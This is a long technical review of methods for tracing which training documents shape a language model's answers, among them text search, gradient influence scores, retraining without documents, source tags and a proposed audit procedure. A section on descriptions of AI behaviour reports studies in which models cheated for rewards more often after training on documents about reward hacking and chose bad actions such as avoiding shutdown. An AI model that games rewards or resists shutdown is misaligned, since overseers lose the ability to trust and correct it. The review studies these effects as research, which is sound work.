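The usual baseline is BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains. It gives rare words more weight and marks down long documents. BM25 doesn't use the model, so it gives the same list for any two models that were trained on the same corpus and gave the same answer.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for exact wording instead. The system searches all the training data of the largest OLMo 2 model, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Its index lists every position in that data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The entries that share the longest beginning with a string are next to where the string would fall in this order, so the system needs only one lookup for each position in the answer to find the longest match starting there. It keeps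 the matches with the rarest combinations of words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks them with BM25. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

On 98 test conversations, a human judge gave the top document from an early version of OLMoTrace an average relevance of 1.90 out of 3. Liu and colleagues warn that the documents are not causes of the answer and may not support it. OLMoTrace's exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured this weakness on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of 7 tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a method designed for such changes.

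### Estimating influence from gradients

Gradient methods start from a formula for the effect of a training document z on a question and its answer, q:

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

L is the model's prediction error on a text. The gradient ∇L(z) contains, for each parameter, the rate at which the error on z changes as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient. If the gradients of z and q point the same way, a training step on z also makes the answer more probable.

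The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the error on the whole corpus rises as the parameters move in each direction. Removing z would barely shift the parameters in directions where the error rises sharply, because even a small shift would raise the error on the other documents. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this. The result is proportional to the estimated rise in error on the answer if the developers removed z and retrained.

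The formula assumes that training has reached a point of minimum error, but developers usually stop large models earlier. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) add in *Under the Influence* that the true effect of removing one document depends heavily on chance differences between training runs. The calculation is also far too large to do exactly, because H would have 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion parameters.

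TrackStar, the method that Chang and colleagues tested with their extra training step, replaces each gradient with a shorter, corrected list:

G(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V).

V holds the typical squared size of the gradient for each parameter, and dividing by its square root stops a few volatile parameters from dominating. P compresses each gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536 by random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. R approximates the Hessian. The researchers estimated it partly from the test questions, so that features common to all of them, such as the phrase "is located in the following country", count for less.

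The score is the cosine of the angle between G(z) and G(q), so their magnitudes don't affect it. Long, irrelevant documents often have large gradients and would otherwise rank near the top.

### TrackStar on a whole corpus

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They then ranked all the passages for each of 5,415 facts, each of which had a prompt for the model to complete. Another model judged whether a passage stated the fact. In a manual check, 13% of the passages it accepted did not state the fact, and 11% of those it rejected did.

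The first measure in the table is mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A method scores 1 for a fact if its top-ranked passage states the fact, 1/2 if the first such passage is second, and so on. The last column gives the average rise in the answer's probability after one training step on one of the ten top-ranked passages. Gecko is a Google model that compares texts by meaning.

| Method | MRR | Passage stating the fact in the top ten | Effect of one training step |
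|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradients, without R or the cosine | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradients, without R | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had about two and a half times as much effect on the model.

The one-step test somewhat favours gradient methods, since the effect of a single small step depends mainly on how well the two gradients line up. The test also starts from the finished model, so a passage that taught the model a fact early in training may have little effect now because the model has already learned it. Chang and colleagues suspect that this saturation affected their results for the most common facts, for which fewer of the top passages stated the fact or mentioned the people and places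 involved.

### Names, guesses and wrong answers

Many of the influential passages seem to help the model guess the answer. For moderately common facts, which had 100 to 1,000 passages mentioning both the subject and the answer, close to 40% of the top passages stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of the name of the subject or the answer.

When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a professor, Alemayehu Mariam, and the second was a comment on a song by Alemayehu Eshete with "Addis Ababa" in the title. For a question about the language of a Lars Johansson, the top passage was a birth record for a Lars Johan Larsson. A model can also learn the form of an answer from a passage. For a question about who Disneyland is named after, the top result was a page about a town named after Robert Gerlaw. Some results were noise,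 such as a podcast about video games for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded.

The researchers also looked for the passages behind the model's 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, whom the answer key lists as a comedian. For most of the others, the passages matched only part of a name, which suggests the model was guessing.

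TrackStar may have missed some passages that contained the mistake, and today's models have far more factual knowledge than this one had. Still, an investigator with an open corpus should check whether any document contains the answer 34 before treating it as a copied error.

### Has the gap closed?

As models grew and trained for longer, the documents that influenced an answer overlapped more with the documents that stated the fact, but the two sets still did not fully match. Later researchers have tried to find out whether the remaining mismatch comes from the models or from the attribution methods.

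BM25 had an advantage in these tests partly because documents that state a fact usually share words with the question. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reduced this overlap by changing names in the training documents, for example from Microsoft to Google, and trained models on the altered facts. With Llama 3.1 8B, BM25's top 50 results included 31% of the relevant documents, compared with 63% for cosine similarity between gradients. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts, which needs no gradients, did equally well. No method was best on all the benchmark's tasks.

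Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found a more basic flaw. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, varying the number of differently worded documents per fact. They measured recall, the share of a fact's N documents that a method placed in its top N. When N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a well-known gradient method, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for the more elaborate EK-FAC. Recall stayed high for BM25, helped by the unusual words in the invented facts.

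They traced the problem to a few important words whose signal the rest of the document drowned out. The usual error measure makes this worse. If the model gives a word probability p, then

gradient of the usual error = (1 − p) × gradient of the negative log-odds,

where the log-odds are log[p/(1 − p)]. For a word that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the factor is 0.01. A document's most informative words therefore almost vanish from its score once the model has learned them.

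Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one setting with 50 documents per fact and many misleading documents, the recall of a plain gradient product rose from 0.01 to 1.00. Either change alone raised it to only about 0.3. The log-odds also helped in an established test that involves removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. The resulting drop in accuracy grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the log-odds, and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC with both changes.

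These experiments added facts to models that had already been trained. Sindlinger and colleagues instead trained small models from scratch, with and without the sentences about particular facts. They then applied three gradient methods to facts that the models knew only when trained with those sentences. On average, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of one method's top results mentioned only one of the two, and 19% mentioned both. An earlier study led by Laura Ruis used models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, it found documents supporting the fact in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

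Different attribution methods can also name different documents. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven models. Rankings based on gradients, internal representations, meaning and shared words agreed little with one another, and how much they agreed depended on the task.

Scale is another obstacle. TrackStar's compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes. At the same rate, OLMo 2's training data would need about 2,500 terabytes. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Kim, 2026) stores each number in a single bit. On OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, this was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage per document. *LoRIF* (2026) handles models with up to 70 billion parameters. But both studies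 ranked examples from the much smaller datasets used to fine-tune large models, and both methods still require computing a gradient for every document.

Gradient methods now match text search on small collections, especially where the wording offers few clues. No published study appears to have repeated the whole-corpus comparison with the 2026 corrections. Until one does, text search is the better way to find documents that state an answer, and it already works on trillions of tokens.

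### Originals and copies

Even a perfect influence score would often fail to distinguish the bridge report, R, from the encyclopedia article, S, because a passage's gradient depends only on its wording and the model's parameters. Two identical copies of S get identical scores from the finished model, whoever published them, and near-identical copies get nearly identical scores. If R and S both report that the bridge fell in 1987 because of a cracked hanger, those sentences may get similar scores.

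The scores also understate the combined effect of many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that a model trained on n copies of S gives the answer 34 with probability n/(n + 10). With 300 copies, the probability is 0.97. Removing one copy lowers it by about 0.0001. Adding up that effect for all 300 copies gives only 0.03, but removing them all would lower the probability by 0.97. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the standard method for groups, which adds up individual scores, assumes that documents contribute independently. It proves that similar examples with the same label are redundant in classification tasks, and corrects the sum with a term for each pair.

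A similar problem affects documents placed in a model's prompt. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) hid one place where a document stated a fact and checked whether the model could still answer. When the input contained a second copy, 76–94% of correct answers stayed correct. Training is a different process, but in both cases an investigator who removes one source and sees no change may wrongly conclude that the model never used it.

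A high score for S doesn't show that R was unnecessary either. It means S pushes the finished model towards the answer, which could be true whether the model first learned the fact from R, from S or from both. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) make the general point that the effects of removing a document, giving it more weight and replacing a whole mixture of documents are separate questions, and an estimate for one doesn't answer the others.

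Length may bias the comparison against originals. R has 600 pages, and a system like TrackStar would have to cut it into roughly 200 passages, each with many sentences unrelated to the question. S fits in one short passage. Sindlinger and colleagues found that short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked surprisingly high, and attributed this to the step that scales all gradients to the same magnitude. Scoring only the most relevant tokens, as Yu and colleagues do, should reduce this bias, but nobody seems to have tested it on long originals and their summaries.

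Attribution is more useful for details that only one of the documents contains. If the model names the inspector, the investigator can search the whole corpus for his name without computing an influence score. If the name appears only in R, R is almost certainly the source, provided that the search covered misspellings, translations and the fine-tuning data.

### Removing documents and retraining

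The direct test of influence is to retrain the model without the documents in question. To compare R with S, researchers would need four versions of the corpus. The table uses invented probabilities to show how the results might look if the full corpus had several copies of R and hundreds of S.

| Model's answer | Full corpus | Without R | Without S | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge fell in 1987 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
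| 34 recommendations | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The inspector's name | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Removing either source alone has little effect on the year, and only the last column shows that the answer depended on having one of them. The wrong number depends on S, and the inspector's name depends on R. Removing R makes the wrong number more likely because R corrected it.

This is difficult in real corpora because "without S" has to mean without any copy, paraphrase or translation of S. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) continued training an English model on Persian text from which they had removed chosen facts. Deleting every sentence that mentioned both the subject and the answer did not fully remove the signal, so they also tried deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject. As a control, they removed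 a similar amount of text at random but kept all the facts. A study of R and S should have a similar control, perhaps one that removes other official reports of the same length.

Chance also affects the results. The Wikipedia model that Sindlinger and colleagues trained got 20.5% of 3,221 facts right, and a model trained without the relevant sentences still got 17.3% right. The second model missed 261 facts that the first got right, but the percentages imply that it also gained about 160. Some gains could be explained, such as when deleting the text about Warsaw removed a likely wrong answer to questions about other capitals. But the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the losses may also be due to chance. Comparing one pair of models would therefore prove little about a single fact like the inspector's name.

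Repeating the training takes a lot of computation, usually estimated at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Chang and colleagues' training made two passes through C4, which required about 1.5 × 10²² operations, or roughly 10,000 hours on one modern AI chip. At that rate, five training runs on each of four corpora would take about 200,000 hours. Sindlinger and colleagues estimate that reproducing all their experiments would take about 730 hours, but their models were small and knew few facts.

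*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that needs less computation. It starts from a saved intermediate state of the model, edits the relevant documents in the next stretch of training data, and repeats only that stretch of training. The edits affected what the model learned, but the usual ways of finding relevant documents did not fully account for its knowledge. The test also can't undo what the model learned before the saved state. If the model had already seen S a hundred times, editing the next ten copies might make no difference.

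### Teaching a model to name its sources

A developer can also build attribution into training. Khalifa and colleagues taught models to cite individual documents, as did Huang and colleagues. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) teaches a model to name the dataset behind its answer, because developers usually add or remove whole datasets.

Researchers fine-tuned two models with 8 billion parameters on five datasets, covering invented authors, medical advice, common misconceptions, unsafe requests and hazardous knowledge. Each example appeared both in its ordinary form and with a special marker at the start and a tag for its dataset at the end. After training, the models added a tag only when the prompt included the marker. The table shows how often the tag was correct on new questions, averaged over the datasets, alongside results for external methods that compare the answer with the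 training data.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Longest shared sequence of words | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Similarity of meaning | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

DebugLM gives the tag along with the answer and needs no outside index. It also kept working when the answer was a single letter, while the outside methods failed. But the small classifier did slightly better on the main test without access to the model's parameters. The five datasets cover such different subjects that a program can usually guess the source by reading the question and answer. A correct tag is therefore weak evidence about which data caused the answer.

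A second experiment raises the same doubt. Mo and colleagues asked questions that required facts from two tagged sources and sampled ten responses to each question. Both correct tags appeared among the ten responses for more than 99% of questions. However, only 30% of one model's answers and 21% of the other's were correct, so the models could evidently name the right sources without being able to use their contents. The scoring also didn't penalise extra tags.

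Mo and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't add the method to a finished model and that it may not work with millions of overlapping sources. Someone could also fine-tune a model to give false tags, which would make invented claims look well sourced.

The main difficulty with originals and derivatives is that they overlap. If official reports had one tag and encyclopedias another, the year 1987 would appear under both, and the model might learn to give the more common tag. For a fairer test, researchers could invent several hundred facts on the same subject and randomly assign each one to dataset A or dataset B. The subject would then give no clue to the dataset, so a model that named the right one much more than half the time must have stored the link between each fact and its tag. This would show where a fact appeared in the training data, but researchers would still have to retrain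 the model without that dataset to find out whether the model needed it to learn the fact.

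## Can a skill be learned from descriptions alone, and would a test show it?

An investigator with an open corpus can search it for the inspector's name, but a skill, such as calculating the load on a bridge hanger, has no fixed wording to search for, and the numbers in a given question may not appear in any document. Thousands of textbook exercises, forum answers and computer programs may each have contributed a little to the skill. A capable model might also work out the method from general physics when asked, without having trained on any document about bridges.

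### Which documents influence a calculation?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared the documents that influence calculations with those that influence factual answers. They used two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and sampled 5 million passages of 512 tokens from the training data. For each model, they estimated every passage's influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The mathematical questions involved simple arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation. The models wrote out their working.

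Passages that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence others with different numbers, whereas a passage that influenced one factual answer usually had no special influence on other factual answers. When the researchers repeated the analysis with questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning, this correlation in influence mostly disappeared. It seems to come mostly from the shared method and partly from the shared layout of the working.

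The 500 most influential passages contained the answer to 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers did find passages in the sample that gave the result of a step, but these ranked below the top 500. The highest-ranked passages more often showed how to do the calculation. For all 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included computer code or a formula for finding a slope.

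Individual passages also had less influence on calculations than on facts, relative to the amount of information in the answer, so removing any one passage would probably change little.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare passages outside the sample, though they think this unlikely for such easy sums. Their method, EK-FAC, may also have missed some answers, since the weakness that Yu and colleagues found with common facts probably applies to sums like 7 − 4 = 3. But this wouldn't explain why code for calculating slopes ranked so high.

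Later work supports the idea that models can learn procedures separately from facts. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learn language, code and mathematics better if they first train on structured data with no real-world content.

### Learning to act on a description

Influence scores can't show whether a description is enough to teach a skill. To test that, researchers have to train a model on descriptions and withhold the examples. In *Taken out of context*, an early experiment of this kind, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots. One chatbot, Pangolin, answers in German, and another gives the international calling code of any country. The test prompt gave a chatbot's name and a question, and the model passed if it answered as that chatbot would.

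Before training, GPT-3 passed 2% of the time. After training on 300 copies of each description, it passed at most 6% of the time, which the researchers did not consider a real improvement. With 300 paraphrases of each description instead, it passed 17% of the time. Even small models learned to recall the descriptions when asked about them, so testing what a model knows about a task can give a very different result from testing whether it does the task.

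A second test showed that descriptions can affect what a model later learns from rewards. The researchers trained two versions of a smaller model, one with the descriptions of Pangolin and one without. They then rewarded both for writing positive film reviews and gave a reward about ten times larger for answering in German, which the prompt did not mention. After 500 training steps, the version trained on the descriptions answered in German 88% of the time, while the other version never found the larger reward.

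These models could already write German, so they only had to learn from the descriptions when to use it. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn a new procedure. They generated random arithmetic functions in Python and gave them invented names. They first trained a model on the code of 100 functions with 30 worked examples of each, then on the code of another 100 functions without examples. In the test, the model received the name of one of these functions and a number, and had to give the result.

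Qwen3-14B got 37% right after both stages. It got none right before training, and few or none after either stage alone. The model therefore had to learn how code relates to results before it could learn from code without examples. After that, training on a function's code worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked examples. Models learned less from plain-English descriptions of the functions than from code, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Models were also less reliable when they relied on training than when the prompt included the code.

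Models need similar preparation to supply facts in a list, and *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* shows that paraphrases do not replace it. The score was 38% when 5% of the other facts in training appeared in various forms of request, but 0.3% when the researchers used extra paraphrases instead.

Explanations may be less useful for skills that are harder to reduce to rules. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) studied a grammar book for Kalamang, a language that the models they tested had almost certainly not seen in training. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole book or parts of it in the prompt, and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with reference translations. When translating into Kalamang, Gemini scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with just its example sentences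 and their word-by-word glosses, and 4.5 points lower than with a short prompt containing a small selection of those examples. When translating into English, it scored 0.3 points lower with the whole book than with the examples alone. It did much worse with only the explanations than with only the examples, although the explanations were several times longer. But the book is meant for linguists, not learners, and a prompt may not have the same effect as training.

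### Descriptions of how AI systems behave

Descriptions can also change what a model tends to do. For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model Claude. One set, of about 150 million tokens, described Claude as prone to reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The other set, of about 92 million tokens, described Claude as never doing this. Neither set included demonstrations.

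The researchers then gave models tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a persuasive product review from a list of specifications. The largest model in their main series cheated 4.7% of the time before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on the first set of documents and fell to 3.5% after the second. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so exposure to those words can't explain why the rates moved in opposite directions. The results are preliminary, and one model in the series showed no increase after the first set.

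Further training of the kind developers normally use weakened most of these effects and removed the most serious ones. But the documents still affected some models that very rarely sought rewards after this training. When the researchers then trained these models in an environment that encouraged cheating, those trained on the first set of documents sought rewards much more often than the others.

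Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on four versions of a corpus. Two versions contained added documents, about 1% of the text, that described AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations. The researchers then tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action, such as accepting or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

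| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The first column partly tests whether models remember similar stories, because for each of those scenarios the researchers had generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced much the same choice. The second column is better evidence of a general tendency, and it shows a large effect from the documents about good behaviour but none from those about bad behaviour.

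After all four models received the same further training, the one trained with added documents about AI behaving badly chose the bad action less often than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. An investigator who tested only the finished models would have guessed wrong about which of the two had trained on more such documents.

### Behaviour that appears only later

In one recent experiment, the first round of tests alone would have missed the effect of training on descriptions. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, generated 1,000 documents about each of several fictitious characters, each with two unrelated habits. For example, Ducky explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. After training on these documents mixed with ordinary web text, two open models showed either habit rarely or not at all.

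The researchers then trained the models on examples of only one habit, such as the rubber-duck style, and the models also began telling users to let their friendships go. Across three characters and two models, the second habit appeared in 23–93% of responses, although the models had never trained on an example of it. It did not appear in models trained on the examples without the documents. It stayed rare, at 0–10%, when one of the models trained on the documents and then on examples of a different habit, such as explaining science like a conventional teacher.

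An investigator who guessed the right prompt could have found the second habit earlier. Without any further training, the model discouraged friendships in 45% of responses when the prompt told it only to explain science like a rubber duck.

Finding the source would still be difficult. In another version of the experiment, a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. After training on both sets and on examples of the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses. No document mentioned both rubber ducks and whisky, so a search for one linking them would find nothing. These were small models fine-tuned on many documents about a few characters, and such links may be weaker in a natural corpus.

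### Originals and restatements

A model that applies a method well may not have trained on the text that sets the method out in full, since experiments with controlled documents suggest that restatements often teach better. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' models learned invented events better from varied documents than from bare outlines, even though they had memorised most of the outlines almost perfectly. The comparison isn't quite fair, because there were far fewer outlines, so the models trained on each one more often.

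The same study shows why such experiments need invented events that are withheld from training. Models improved almost as much on questions about the withheld events as on questions about the events in their training data. Training on ordinary web text produced no such gain, so the improvement came from the fictional documents. However, the models may have learned the documents' general style, or details that several events shared. If a model might have trained on similar documents, a good score on questions about one document is therefore weak evidence that it trained on that document.

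Lee and colleagues' models likewise did best on multiple-choice questions after training only on restatements. The restatements contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals did, which is evidence against the explanation that they gave away the answers. The advantage of restatements grew with model size, and a model with 1 billion parameters gained little from them.

Other studies suggest that repeating a statement is a poor way to teach a model to use it. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, models trained on the same statement of a fact over and over were worse at applying the fact or combining it with others than models trained on restatements, questions and implications. *New News* (2025) tested several ways of restating invented news stories and found that questions and answers written by the model itself worked best. *Learning Facts at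 Scale with Active Reading* (2025) let a model choose its own ways to study a document, and its choices included many of the same techniques, such as paraphrases and practice questions.

So skilful use of a method is, if anything, a sign that a model trained on explanations and exercises. It is weak evidence about whether the model also trained on the original.

### A procedure with a missing step

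To tell the original from the explanations, an investigator would need a procedure that they describe differently. Suppose a bridge authority gives every hanger a four-digit number, followed by a check digit that helps catch copying mistakes. A technical specification that few people have read sets out the procedure:

1. Multiply the four digits by 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, and add the results.
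2. Divide the total by 11. The remainder is the check digit.
3. If the remainder is 10, write 4 instead.

Dozens of popular tutorials explain the first two steps but omit the third, and none of their worked examples has a remainder of 10.

For hanger 3142, the total is 6 + 3 + 16 + 10 = 35 and the remainder is 2, so the specification and the tutorials agree. For hanger 1239, the total is 2 + 6 + 12 + 45 = 65 and the remainder is 10, and only the specification gives the check digit as 4.

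About one number in eleven has a remainder of 10, so a model that had learned the tutorials perfectly would be right about 91% of the time on randomly chosen hangers. An ordinary test would hardly reveal the gap. On hanger 1239, the model might write 10. It might also infer that the answer has to be a single character and write X, as publishers do in the older ten-digit book numbers, but it would have no particular reason to write 4.

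A model trained only on the specification could write 4, but it might make more mistakes on ordinary hangers because it has never trained on a worked example. Cook and colleagues trained models on a function's code without examples, and the models still failed most of the time. A model trained without the tutorials could therefore score lower overall than one trained without the specification.

A model trained on both descriptions and examples would probably do best. Cook and colleagues ran a similar comparison with new ciphers that shift letters along the alphabet. When GPT-4o was trained on examples that mostly used a few common shifts, it did worse on unusual ones. Training on the cipher's code made its performance more even across shifts, and training on both the code and examples gave the best results.

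The outcome is less certain if the tutorials contradict the specification, for instance by giving 0 in an example where the remainder is 10. *Tell, don't show* (2023) found that statements in training data can influence a model even when they conflict with examples, and that this influence grows only modestly with model size. A model may also have learned which source is more reliable. Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two invented news outlets. For some of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions without a source, and 75% of these agreed with one outlet. When asked about the other chatbots, the model repeated that outlet's version 92% of the time. Similarly, a model might follow the tutorials over the specification if the tutorials had usually agreed with the other documents in its training data.

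The table gives invented probabilities for the version in which the tutorials simply omit the third step.

| Training text | Correct on an ordinary hanger | Writes 4 when the remainder is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials only | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Specification only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If a model is good at ordinary hangers, the main question is whether it trained on the tutorials alone or on both the tutorials and the specification. An answer of 4 has a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.02 = 30 in favour of both. Any other answer has a ratio of 0.40/0.98, or about 0.4, so it is much weaker evidence that the model didn't train on the specification than a 4 is that it did. Testing ten more hangers with a remainder of 10 would add little, because all the answers depend on the same rule. An answer of 4 is also evidence only that the model trained on some document that includes the third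 step, which could be a forum post correcting the tutorials.

Reasoning from first principles can remove the difference. Suppose the specification said to write X instead of 4. A capable model that knew only the tutorials might see the problem, remember the book numbers and write X 80% of the time. If a model that had also trained on the specification did so 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Stronger models are better at filling such gaps, so as models improve, supplying a sensible missing step becomes weaker evidence that a model trained on the specification. Reasoning can also hide what a model learned from the specification. A model that had learned the official 4 might take it for a misprint and write X, much as scribes replaced a rare word with a familiar one.

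An investigator can measure how easy the step is to guess by giving the tutorials to a control model trained on neither source, then asking it for the check digit of hanger 1239. If the control model often gives the official answer, the step is not a useful probe. Preventing the model under investigation from writing out its reasoning might reduce guessing, but Cook and colleagues' models were less accurate when they couldn't do this, so more models that had learned the rule would fail too. It may be better to ask directly what to do when the remainder is 10, since models recall descriptions more easily than they act on them.

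No published study appears to have tested models on a procedure with a missing step, but Cook and colleagues' materials could be used for one. They include a plain-English description of each arithmetic function. Researchers could delete the rule for one special case from each description but keep it in the code. They could then train separate models on the descriptions, the code or both, and test them on inputs to which the rule applies. If half the deleted rules were easy to guess and half were arbitrary, the results would show how much smaller the difference between the models is when they can infer the missing step.

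## How could an auditor combine these tests?

Suppose an auditor can only ask a commercial model questions, and wants to know whether it learned about the footbridge from the commission's report, R, or only from the encyclopedia article, S. The model may answer questions about obscure details correctly by guessing. If it repeats a mistake from S, that suggests it learned from S but doesn't rule out R. The results are easier to interpret if the auditor asks about both the details and the mistakes, and puts the same questions to models that never trained on R. This procedure is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, but no published study appears to have carried out the whole audit.

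### Collating the documents and writing the questions

The auditor first collates R with its known derivatives, comparing them point by point and recording every difference. The derivatives include S and its copies, as well as translations, newspaper stories, textbooks and forum posts. The auditor counts websites that copy one another as a single document.

The record also needs dates, because encyclopedia articles change. If S gave the number of recommendations as 34 until 2019 and someone then corrected it to 43, a model that answers 43 may have trained on the newer version. Each version of S that differs on a relevant point should have its own entry.

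From this record, the auditor writes three sets of questions:

- details that only R contains, such as the inspector's name
- points that S gets wrong
- details that R and S both give correctly, such as the year.

The questions about R should cover all its chapters. A newspaper story that the auditor missed would probably deal with one episode, so it could explain several correct answers about that episode but not correct answers from across the report. The mistakes in S should be as arbitrary and unconnected as possible. The shared details can't distinguish the two sources, but they show whether the model knows about the bridge at all and understands the questions.

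A poorly chosen question format can ruin the comparison. When Zhang and colleagues tested a rival method for detecting related models, its AUC was 0.56 when many of the models received questions in a different format from the source model, and 0.99 when all of them received plain text. An auditor could use spare questions to choose a format for each model, as Zhang and colleagues did. Their own method performed about as well with 40 questions as with 100, so a few dozen good questions may be enough.

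Finding enough mistakes may be the harder part, because an encyclopedia article of a few hundred words is unlikely to contain even 20. For most documents, an auditor would have to combine several reports from the same publisher with the articles that summarise them.

### Controls and a fixed plan

The control models show how often a model gives each answer without the source in question. To test for R, the ideal control has trained on the same web text as the suspect, including any derivatives that the auditor overlooked, but not on R. To test for S, the control must lack S and all its copies, which is difficult because nearly every large corpus contains encyclopedias. A model trained before S was written would work, but otherwise the auditor might have to train one. The controls should also be about as capable as the suspect, since a stronger model guesses better.

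The choice of control model made little difference to Zhang and colleagues' AUC, which was 0.959 to 0.967 with any one of three controls and 0.973 with all three together. But they used the control only to discard common mistakes. Here the auditor also uses it to estimate the probability of a mistake without S, so an unsuitable control would directly distort the result.

Before testing the suspect model, the auditor should write down the questions, the acceptable answers, how refusals will be treated and how the result will be calculated, and give this plan to someone else for safekeeping. Otherwise the auditor could too easily decide afterwards that an inconvenient question was badly worded. The people who mark the replies should not know which model wrote them.

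### A trial on a model with an open corpus

The auditor should then try the whole procedure on a model with a searchable corpus, such as OLMo 2, where the right answer can be looked up. A single report gives only one trial, so a better test would use, say, 30 official reports that are in the corpus and 30 similar ones that are not, each with an encyclopedia article about it. Even if the procedure detects none of the 30 absent reports, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 10%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 absent reports with no false positives.

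The trial would also provide estimates for the calculation, such as how often a model trained on a summary repeats the summary's mistakes, and whether it tends to repeat several together. These estimates might differ for a commercial model, which is probably larger and memorizes more.

### A worked case

Suppose the audit produces the results below. All the numbers are invented.

| Questions | What the auditor counts | Suspect | Control |
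|---|---|---|---|
| 40 details found only in R | correct answers | 8 | 7 |
| 20 points that S gets wrong | S's mistake | 14 | 2 |
| The same 20 points | R's true reading | 4 | 4 |
| 40 details in both R and S | correct answers | 36 | not needed |

The suspect repeats S's mistakes far more often than the control does. With the earlier probabilities of repeating a mistake, 0.7 for a model trained on S and 0.1 for any other, each repeated mistake multiplies the odds that the suspect trained on S by 7, and each of the six other answers divides them by 3. The likelihood ratio for all 20 questions is

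7^14 × (1/3)^6 ≈ 930 million.

This figure is far too high, because it treats the 20 answers as independent. Suppose the mistakes fall into four passages of S, with five in each, and a model either learns a whole passage or misses it. The 20 answers then carry only as much information as four. Survey statisticians have a formula for this kind of overlap:

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

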